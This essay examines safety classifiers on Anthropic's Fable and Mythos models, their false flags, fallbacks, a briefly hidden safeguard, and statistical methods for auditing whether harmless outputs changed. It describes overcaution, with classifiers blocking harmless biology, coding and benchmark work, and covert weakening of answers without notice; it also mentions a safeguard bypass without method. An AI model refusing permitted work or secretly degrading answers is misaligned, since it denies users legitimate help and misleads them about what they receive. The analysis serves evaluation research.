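The first version, an improved system that targeted chemical weapons, increased refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It followed a prototype that was built mainly to be hard to bypass and refused far more requests.

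### A cheap probe before the stronger classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the request. This exchange classifier was more reliable but used about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to score every answer.

To save compute, a smaller classifier first scored all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger, stronger one, which made the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore used a little computing time without the user noticing. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it accounted for about 77% of the total because it ran on everything.

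The final system replaces that first stage with a linear probe. A probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe flags an exchange, the second stage combines a probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

Two changes to the probe's training affect how it treats harmless text. The probe averages its raw scores (logits) over a sliding window of recent tokens, so one odd token cannot stop an answer. In a ten-token window, one logit of +8 among nine of −4 gives an average of −2.8, or a 6% probability of harm, whereas that token alone would have scored over 99.9%. The training loss also puts most of its weight on the tokens that best indicate whether a text is harmful. The probe can then rate an innocent opening as harmless even if the text later turns harmful, whereas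 Sharma and colleagues' loss penalizes a low score on that opening.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Since nearly all production traffic is harmless, that is roughly the share of harmless queries it would refuse. The system needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. If the first version added 23.7% to compute, the exchange classifier added about 36% and this system adds about 0.9%.

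In automated tests, the first system refused over 95% of attempts to extract harmful answers, compared with 14% without classifiers. Human testers found the 2026 system even harder to get past, though Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defense is perfect.

Both error rates are averages over all users and apply to classifiers for a narrow set of weapons-related subjects. As with any filter, most false flags probably fall on the few people whose work comes close to the blocked subjects.

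### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have the same weights. Fable has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. A further safeguard concerned the development of advanced AI.

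When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and a notice tells the user. Developers who used Fable through the API got no automatic fallback by default. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. It reported that under 5% of sessions involved a fallback and that in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. With the fallback switched off, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks.

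The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% because it is a share of sessions, which contain many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags fell on them independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, still five times the earlier rate. Fable's classifiers were also much broader. The older ones blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, while Fable's sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

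Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. Anthropic chose to release the model with overly broad safeguards rather than hold it back for weeks or months to refine them.

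Users noticed immediately that the classifiers were flagging harmless requests. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article from August 2026, lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among the main concerns of longtime Claude users.

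### A safeguard that users could not see

The safeguard on AI development worked differently at first. When the system detected a request about building frontier language models, Fable still answered, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", and users got no notice. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed this in the 319-page system card, where readers found it within hours of the release.

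Goldman reports that people who usually disagree about AI policy protested. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the restriction would also hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

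Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologized. Flagged requests on AI development now go visibly to an Opus model, as flagged requests on biology and cybersecurity do. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces on a blog, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release quickly with very few false flags. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

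Anthropic identifies a real conflict between precision and openness, but counting false flags understates the harm of a hidden safeguard. Users who see a fallback can rephrase the request, switch models or complain, but they may rely on an answer that was weakened without their knowledge. A researcher comparing models may also blame the model for a fault that the safeguard introduced. Without the disclosure in the system card, outsiders would have found it very hard to tell the intervention from ordinary variation in quality.

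### Changes from June to November

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

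Anthropic later made the biology classifier less restrictive. In August it rewrote the rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new synthetic data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing, with the greatest benefit for everyday health questions and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5. To illustrate the difficulty of separating beneficial from dangerous research, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose development required scientists to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

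| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| June 11 | AI-development safeguard becomes visible | Original version expected to affect 0.03% of traffic |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | More false flags in routine coding |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session |
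| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, breaks down the last figure into about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If those were the only two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have concerned cybersecurity. Combining the two biology reductions would put fallbacks at about 9% of their launch rate, but this is only a rough guide because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and models.

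These percentages count blocks, which can fall for reasons other than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September improvement to a rule change that lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The improvement was also measured against July's stricter classifier. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, but it has not published the share of flagged requests that were harmless, which would show precision directly.

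Harmless work still triggered the classifiers after the September update. In the GlobeBench tests, for example, Fable 5.1 refused most of the code items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that it widened the cyber safety margin because the new model was more capable. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. If each stronger model needs a wider margin, people doing harmless work near the boundary will keep losing access to the newest capabilities until the classifiers improve faster than the models.

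Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, which go to Opus 5, and high-risk cyber tasks such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), which go to Opus 4.8. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

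### The price of false flags on a coding test

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, any real difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's footnote, which attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. paddo points out that the 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance, and none is about cybersecurity.

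The gap equals three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference, and chance could explain part of it. The footnote also implies that the test used an older classifier than the one Anthropic released, in which case the gap for ordinary users may be smaller. Even so, this kind of comparison shows how much a safeguard lowers performance much better than comparing two models that differ in training.

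### How a fallback changes the answers

If no classifier fires, the user gets exactly the answer that Mythos would have given, with the same probability. If the classifier stops some answers, the composition depends on the fallback model. Let p(y) be Fable's probability of giving answer y, s the share of its answers that the classifier stops, and f(y) the fallback model's probability of giving y. The user receives y with probability

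q(y) = p(y) × [y passes] + s f(y)

Suppose Fable solves a programming request by method X 60% of the time and by method Y 30% of the time, and the classifier stops the other 10% of its answers. If an older model replaces the stopped answers, using X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, the user gets X 69% of the time and Y 31% of the time. The odds of X over Y rise only slightly, from 2:1 to 2.2:1. But if the classifier flags the request itself, the older model writes every answer, and the odds become 9:1.

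When a request is flagged, the user loses the stronger model's whole range of answers, including methods that only that model can find. At launch, this happened to most biology and chemistry requests. The change looks small when averaged over all traffic, but biologists using Fable 5 in June 2026 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8.

A fallback model can also produce harmful answers of its own. In a system card passage that paddo quotes, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A plain refusal avoids this problem but leaves a user whose request was wrongly flagged without an answer.

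### Classifiers compared with trained-in refusals

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, adds classifiers, and looks for patterns of misuse afterward. It reports in the system card that the model itself rarely refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which suggests that the classifiers caused most of the complaints.

Where the classifier does not fire, it preserves the variety of benign answers better than refusal training does, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A novelist who asks for ten plots gets the same range from Fable as from Mythos. Refusal training can affect any subject. For example, a model trained on stock refusals began to refuse grade-school arithmetic. But where the classifier does fire, it can be less precise than training, because it keeps the strong model from answering on a whole subject. A well-trained model could give the harmless part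 of an answer and leave out the rest, as safe completions aim to do.

Fable's classifiers preserve only the variety left after post-training. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through substantial post-training and fine-tuning, and it pays workers to choose between answers, so the reference model for the classifiers is a preference-trained model rather than the base model. A classifier around a model such as OLMo 3 could protect the third or so of the base model's variety that survived post-training, but could not restore the rest. Anthropic has not published a comparable measurement for Mythos, so nobody outside the company can say how much variety it lost before the classifiers were added.

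Trained-in refusals need no extra computation per answer, although they can cost reasoning ability. Classifiers now add about 1% in the published design, but Anthropic has not given a figure for Fable's broader set. They also have costs that a compute figure omits:

- Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch.
- It began to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false flags and new kinds of misuse.

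After business customers objected to the data policy, Fable 5.1 came with a system that keeps the stored data on the customer's own cloud. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treats such responses to customers' concerns as a possible new pattern for model releases.

Transparency depends on how a company uses the classifier. With a visible fallback, the user can see that a safeguard acted and which model answered. The constitution states the boundary in sentences that experts can read and criticize, although Anthropic withholds some details for security. With trained-in refusals, the boundary exists only in the weights, and a user may not notice that the model has hedged or left something out. But a system around a model can conceal its effect just as well, as the hidden safeguard on AI development does.

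Classifiers are much easier to correct than trained-in behavior. Anthropic made the AI-development safeguard visible in two days, built a stricter cyber classifier in under three weeks, and replaced the biology classifier 59 days after launch, all without releasing a new main model. The same biology classifier then protected Fable 5.1. Trained-in behavior has to be checked again after every training run, and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Repairing a trained-in refusal also changes the weights again, which can cause new failures elsewhere. However, the quickly built cyber classifier also produced more false flags.

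A separate classifier also lets a company offer one model under different rules. Anthropic can lift the biology safeguards for a verified laboratory and keep the cyber ones, which would be hard to do with refusals trained into the weights. But if a company publishes its model for download, users can run it without the classifier, and they can leave out a probe that reads the model's activations just as easily. Trained-in refusals are at least part of the download, although a few hundred steps of further training can usually remove them. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to filter the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

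## Measuring whether harmless outputs stayed the same

A count of false flags shows how often a safeguard interrupts harmless work, but not whether the remaining answers are as good or as varied as before. A developer who retrained the model may see no flags at all. To test whether harmless outputs stayed the same, researchers first have to decide what "the same" means, and it has four usable meanings, listed here from weakest to strongest.

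| What stayed the same | How to test it | A change the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | People or a language model rate answers | The model now gives one good answer every time |
| Refusal rate | Count refusals and blocks on harmless prompts | Answers get worse or more alike |
| Variety | Entropy, or how much repeated answers differ | Different answers, equally varied |
| Distribution | KL divergence or a two-sample test | Small or rare changes |

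If the whole distribution of outputs stays the same, then quality, refusals and variety do too. A match on any one of those three doesn't guarantee a match on the other two or on the whole distribution.

### Average quality

Ratings vary from one sample to the next, so researchers need to measure how much the scores of a model and an exact copy of it would differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes this check in its comparison of ways to run models more efficiently, such as storing their weights with less precision. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan drew two answers from the unmodified model and one from each modified version, and a language model rated every answer from 1 to 7. A modified version's score is its rating minus the average of the unmodified model's two ratings.

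The two reference answers come from the same distribution, so the average difference between their scores should be zero even if the judge is biased. Kaplan measured −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Judge noise accounted for only 8% of the variance in a modified version's score, so using more prompts would make the result more precise than using a better judge would.

Very small studies rarely find a significant difference, so finding none is weak evidence that two versions are the same. Kaplan therefore set a limit in advance and called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference fell within ±0.3 points. With 220 prompts, the 95% interval was about ±0.11 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many prompts.

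An average can hide a large loss on one kind of prompt. Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered the score by 0.70 points overall, but by only 0.09 on arithmetic and 1.11 on multi-step problems. A safeguard's damage can be harder to see because it may affect very few prompts. If answers average 6.3 and a filter replaces the answers to 2% of harmless prompts with a refusal rated 1, the average falls by 0.11, well within the limit of 0.3, even though everyone who asks about the affected subject gets a refusal.

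Kaplan's judge also rated each answer in isolation, so a model that gave the same excellent answer 100 times would score as well as one that gave 100 different excellent answers.

### Refusals and the rule of three

If a share p of harmless prompts triggers a block, the chance of seeing no blocks in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

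because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. A test with no false blocks in 250 prompts, the number of safe prompts in XSTest, therefore leaves open a false-block rate of up to 1.2%. To rule out a rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic measured for its 2026 classifier system, a developer needs about 6,000 prompts without a single false block.

That test succeeds reliably only if the true rate is well below 0.05%. At exactly 0.05%, a run of 6,000 prompts would produce three false blocks on average and would have none only 5% of the time. Even at 0.01%, the chance of no false blocks is only 55%. One false block raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts.

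Comparing two versions also takes many prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 1% to 2%, a study needs about 2,300 prompts per version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that the smallest change after fine-tuning that could be reliably detected with 35 harmful requests was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

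The n in these formulas is the number of independent prompts. With 100 answers to each of 60 prompts, n is 60 rather than 6,000, because a classifier that blocks one subject may block all 100 answers to a prompt or none of them. Kaplan's study of fine-tuning used six paraphrases of most questions and treated each group of six as one unit when calculating intervals.

Refusals can also be missing from the text that evaluators read. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have counted no refusals and credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

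### Variety

Researchers can estimate entropy from token probabilities by sampling answers from the model and averaging −ln p(y). Without probabilities, they can count how often each answer recurs, but long answers almost never recur. A sample of 30 different essays gives an estimate of ln 30, or 3.4 nats, whether the model could write 30 essays or 30 billion. Both methods also count two wordings of the same idea as different answers.

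Semantic-diversity scores are meant to compare meanings instead. One method groups answers that make the same point and computes the entropy of the groups. If 30 answers fall into groups of 15, 10 and 5, the entropy is 1.01 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely points. Another averages the distance between the answers' embeddings.

Qiu and colleagues show that two texts can have similar embeddings even when people judge them to be quite different. In one example, two models explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. One wrote a long, structured article, and the other wrote a short answer with a wrong definition. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but people rated their similarity 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 in form. Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity was almost uncorrelated with similarity in length or in the use of headings.

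Nonsense also raises variety scores. Suppose a model writes 40 answers to a prompt. Ten answers make each of three sensible points, and the other 10 are all different gibberish. Grouped by meaning, the answers have an entropy of 1.96 nats, the same as 7.1 equally likely answers. Without the gibberish, the figure is 3. A filter that removed only gibberish would therefore seem to remove more than half of the variety.

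The solution is to remove invalid answers from both models by the same rules before measuring variety. Qiu and colleagues had a language model check every answer for three faults:

- It refuses, addresses a different topic or argues the opposite of what the user asked for.
- It breaks off, is only a stub or contains repeated junk.
- It includes leaked text, such as logs or reasoning notes.

Qiu and colleagues discarded answers with any of these faults but did not judge accuracy or quality. The check removed less than 4% of answers from most trained assistants. For the OLMo 3 base model, it removed 9% or 24%, depending on the examples in its prompt. Because the losses were uneven, they required at least 30 valid answers from each model for every prompt, which excluded 21 of the 300 prompts.

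An audit that uses this procedure to test a safeguard should also report every prompt dropped and the share of answers discarded for each reason. Otherwise, the results can leave out the worst damage. Suppose a classifier blocks 80% of a model's 100 answers to a harmless question about toxins. Only 20 valid answers remain, so the 30-answer rule drops the question.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1:

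TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If a filter removes a share ε of harmless outputs and scales up the rest, the removed answers lose ε in total and the others gain ε, so the distance is exactly ε. It is also ε if the filter replaces the removed outputs with a refusal that the model would never have written. If another model writes the replacements, the distance is at most ε, since that model may sometimes give the answer that the filter removed.

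Suppose one of two equally likely distributions produced an answer. A person who sees only that answer can correctly guess which distribution it came from at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two. With ε = 0.05%, the limit is 50.025%. In the first section's five-answer example, tilting moved the harmless answers a distance of 0.28 from their filtered distribution, so the limit is 64%.

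Distance doesn't show how much a change matters. Kaplan measured the total variation distance, token by token, between a model with 3-bit weights and the original. It averaged 0.16 in English prose and 0.05 in arithmetic. Outputs on multi-step problems differed less from the original model's than prose did but lost more than twice as much quality. Kaplan suggests that alternative words in prose are usually interchangeable, while an alternative in a proof is usually a wrong number.

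### KL divergence and perplexity

To estimate KL(q‖p), researchers sample answers from the changed model q, add up ln q − ln p over the tokens of each answer, and average the totals. This requires the token probabilities of both models, which an outsider can usually get only if the weights are public.

This estimate misses any filter that acts on finished answers, because such a filter doesn't change the model's token probabilities. Perplexity misses these filters for the same reason, so Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity test, although their crowdworkers found the filtered text less fluent than plain GPT-2's. If a filter redraws until an answer passes, researchers can calculate the true divergence from the block rate alone.

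Terrible text can also have low perplexity. In one of Kaplan's pilot runs, a response that degenerated into repetitive nonsense scored 1.151, better than the reference answer's 1.239, because repetition is easy to predict.

### Testing whether two sets of answers have one source

A two-sample test needs only a set of answers from each model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that sell access to open models were serving the published weights. It compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across sets.

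1. Choose a set of prompts and draw answers from the reference model and from the model under test.
2. Choose a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. Answers to different prompts score zero.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where P stands for reference answers and Q for test answers:

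   MMD = average k(P, P′) + average k(Q, Q′) − 2 × average k(P, Q)

4. Pool the answers, shuffle the labels that show which model wrote each one, and recompute the MMD. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. Below 0.05, reject the idea that both sets have one source.

Suppose the reference model tells two stories equally often, and after training it tells the first one 90% of the time. With a kernel that is 1 for identical stories and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.5 within the reference answers, 0.82 within the new answers and 0.5 between the two sets. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the trained model still told the stories equally often.

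With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77%. When Gao and colleagues compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, usually for under a dollar each. In one example, Perplexity's service continued a passage three times and named the same publisher and year each time, while continuations from the original weights varied.

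Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B briefly on code and tested it on continuations of Wikipedia articles. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Developers who retrain a model to fix one behavior should therefore expect measurable changes in its other outputs.

One of the test's main weaknesses is that its kernel measures only how often each token appears at each position. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that writes "red rose" or "blue sky" equally often from one that writes "red sky" or "blue rose" equally often.

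The MMD test also tends to miss rare changes. If a classifier stops a random share ε of answers and another model's answers replace them, the MMD is ε² times the distance between the two models, or one ten-thousandth of that distance at ε = 1%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined services that secretly substitute a cheaper model for some requests. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, no better than chance. Counting blocks is much more sensitive here, since a 1% block rate would produce about six blocks in 600 prompts.

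*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that ranks a service's answers against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly, but computing them requires the local model's token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which several tokens tie for most likely, sets randomness to its minimum and checks whether the same tokens keep appearing. This test uses few tokens to detect changed weights, but it can't show whether ordinary answers became less varied.

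### A proposed audit

The following audit compares a model with and without a safeguard, or before and after safety training. It uses ten categories of harmless prompts, some far from the forbidden subjects and others close to them. The categories could be everyday chat, mathematics, routine coding, defensive security, health questions, school biology, laboratory biology, violent fiction, dark humor, and ordinary requests in African-American English.

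To measure false blocks, the protected model answers 600 different prompts per stratum once each, and people check whether each blocked prompt was really harmless. If a stratum has no false blocks, the upper bound on its false-block rate is 0.5%. If there are none in all 6,000 prompts, the upper bound is 0.05% for that mix of subjects.

**Repeated answers.** For another 40 prompts per stratum, the auditors collect 50 answers to each prompt from the protected model and 100 from the reference model. They split the reference answers into two sets, apply the same validity check to all three sets, and report what it removes. They then compare the sets' quality, variety and distribution. In Kaplan's study, 40 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.3 rating points for most subjects.

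As a control, the two reference sets, which come from the same model, go through every comparison as if they came from different models. Any difference between them is noise, and a safeguard's effect has to exceed it. A second control runs the protected system with the classifier's threshold set so high that it never fires. Any difference larger than the noise would then point to a fault in the surrounding software.

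The auditors record which model wrote each answer and run the tests both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In Kaplan's study of fine-tuning, a model trained on data that was 75% harmful medical advice behaved almost the same as a control model when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often.

Each stratum gets its own row of results, and no overall score replaces the rows. Ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so each should use a stricter level, such as 0.5%.

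The results would also help distinguish removing a tail from sharpening:

| Change to the model | False blocks | Variety of valid answers | Equality test on answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate filter | Almost none | Same as control | Same as control |
| Filter that mistakes one subject for harm | Many in one stratum | Lower there if it blocks only some kinds of answer | Differs there if it blocks only some kinds of answer |
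| Preference training that sharpens | Possibly none | Lower in many strata | Differs in many strata |

The audit needs 66,000 answers. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so at 500 tokens each, the answers would cost about $1,300, not counting reasoning tokens, ratings and human checks. Writing and labeling the prompts would probably cost far more.

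When the equality test finds a difference, the auditors still have to work out what changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and describes how the two sources differ. Another uses the description to score new answers with their sources hidden, and a statistical correction limits false discoveries. When Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt a personality trait, the method identified the trait in every run.

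### What published evaluations include

Anthropic could run this audit more easily than most developers, because Fable and Mythos share their weights. Its system card for version 5.1 already states which of the two each test used, and it includes separate tests for defensive coding. But the company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, so the finding that the model rarely refused harmless requests doesn't cover Fable's additional classifiers, which most users have to go through.

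The June card for Fable 5 has a similar gap. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, but no rate for biology with the classifiers on. That rate would have shown at launch the false blocks that the company reduced in August.

Reporting by subject has already revealed such a difference. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, but on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, the newer model refused more harmless requests as well as more malicious ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but this compares it with other models, not with a version of itself without the safety measures.

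The Fable 5.1 card lists no evaluation of how much repeated answers vary and no test of equality between Fable and Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 card, which follows much the same outline.

Academic studies supply the missing methods but apply them to other questions. Qiu and colleagues draw many answers to each prompt, but they compare models from different companies and training stages, and they discard refusals. Kaplan's two studies have same-model controls and results by subject, but no measure of variety. Pope and colleagues compare models before and after a change, including unlearning, and group prompts by topic. But their second model scores one answer at a time, so it could miss a loss of variety if each answer still looks normal on its own.
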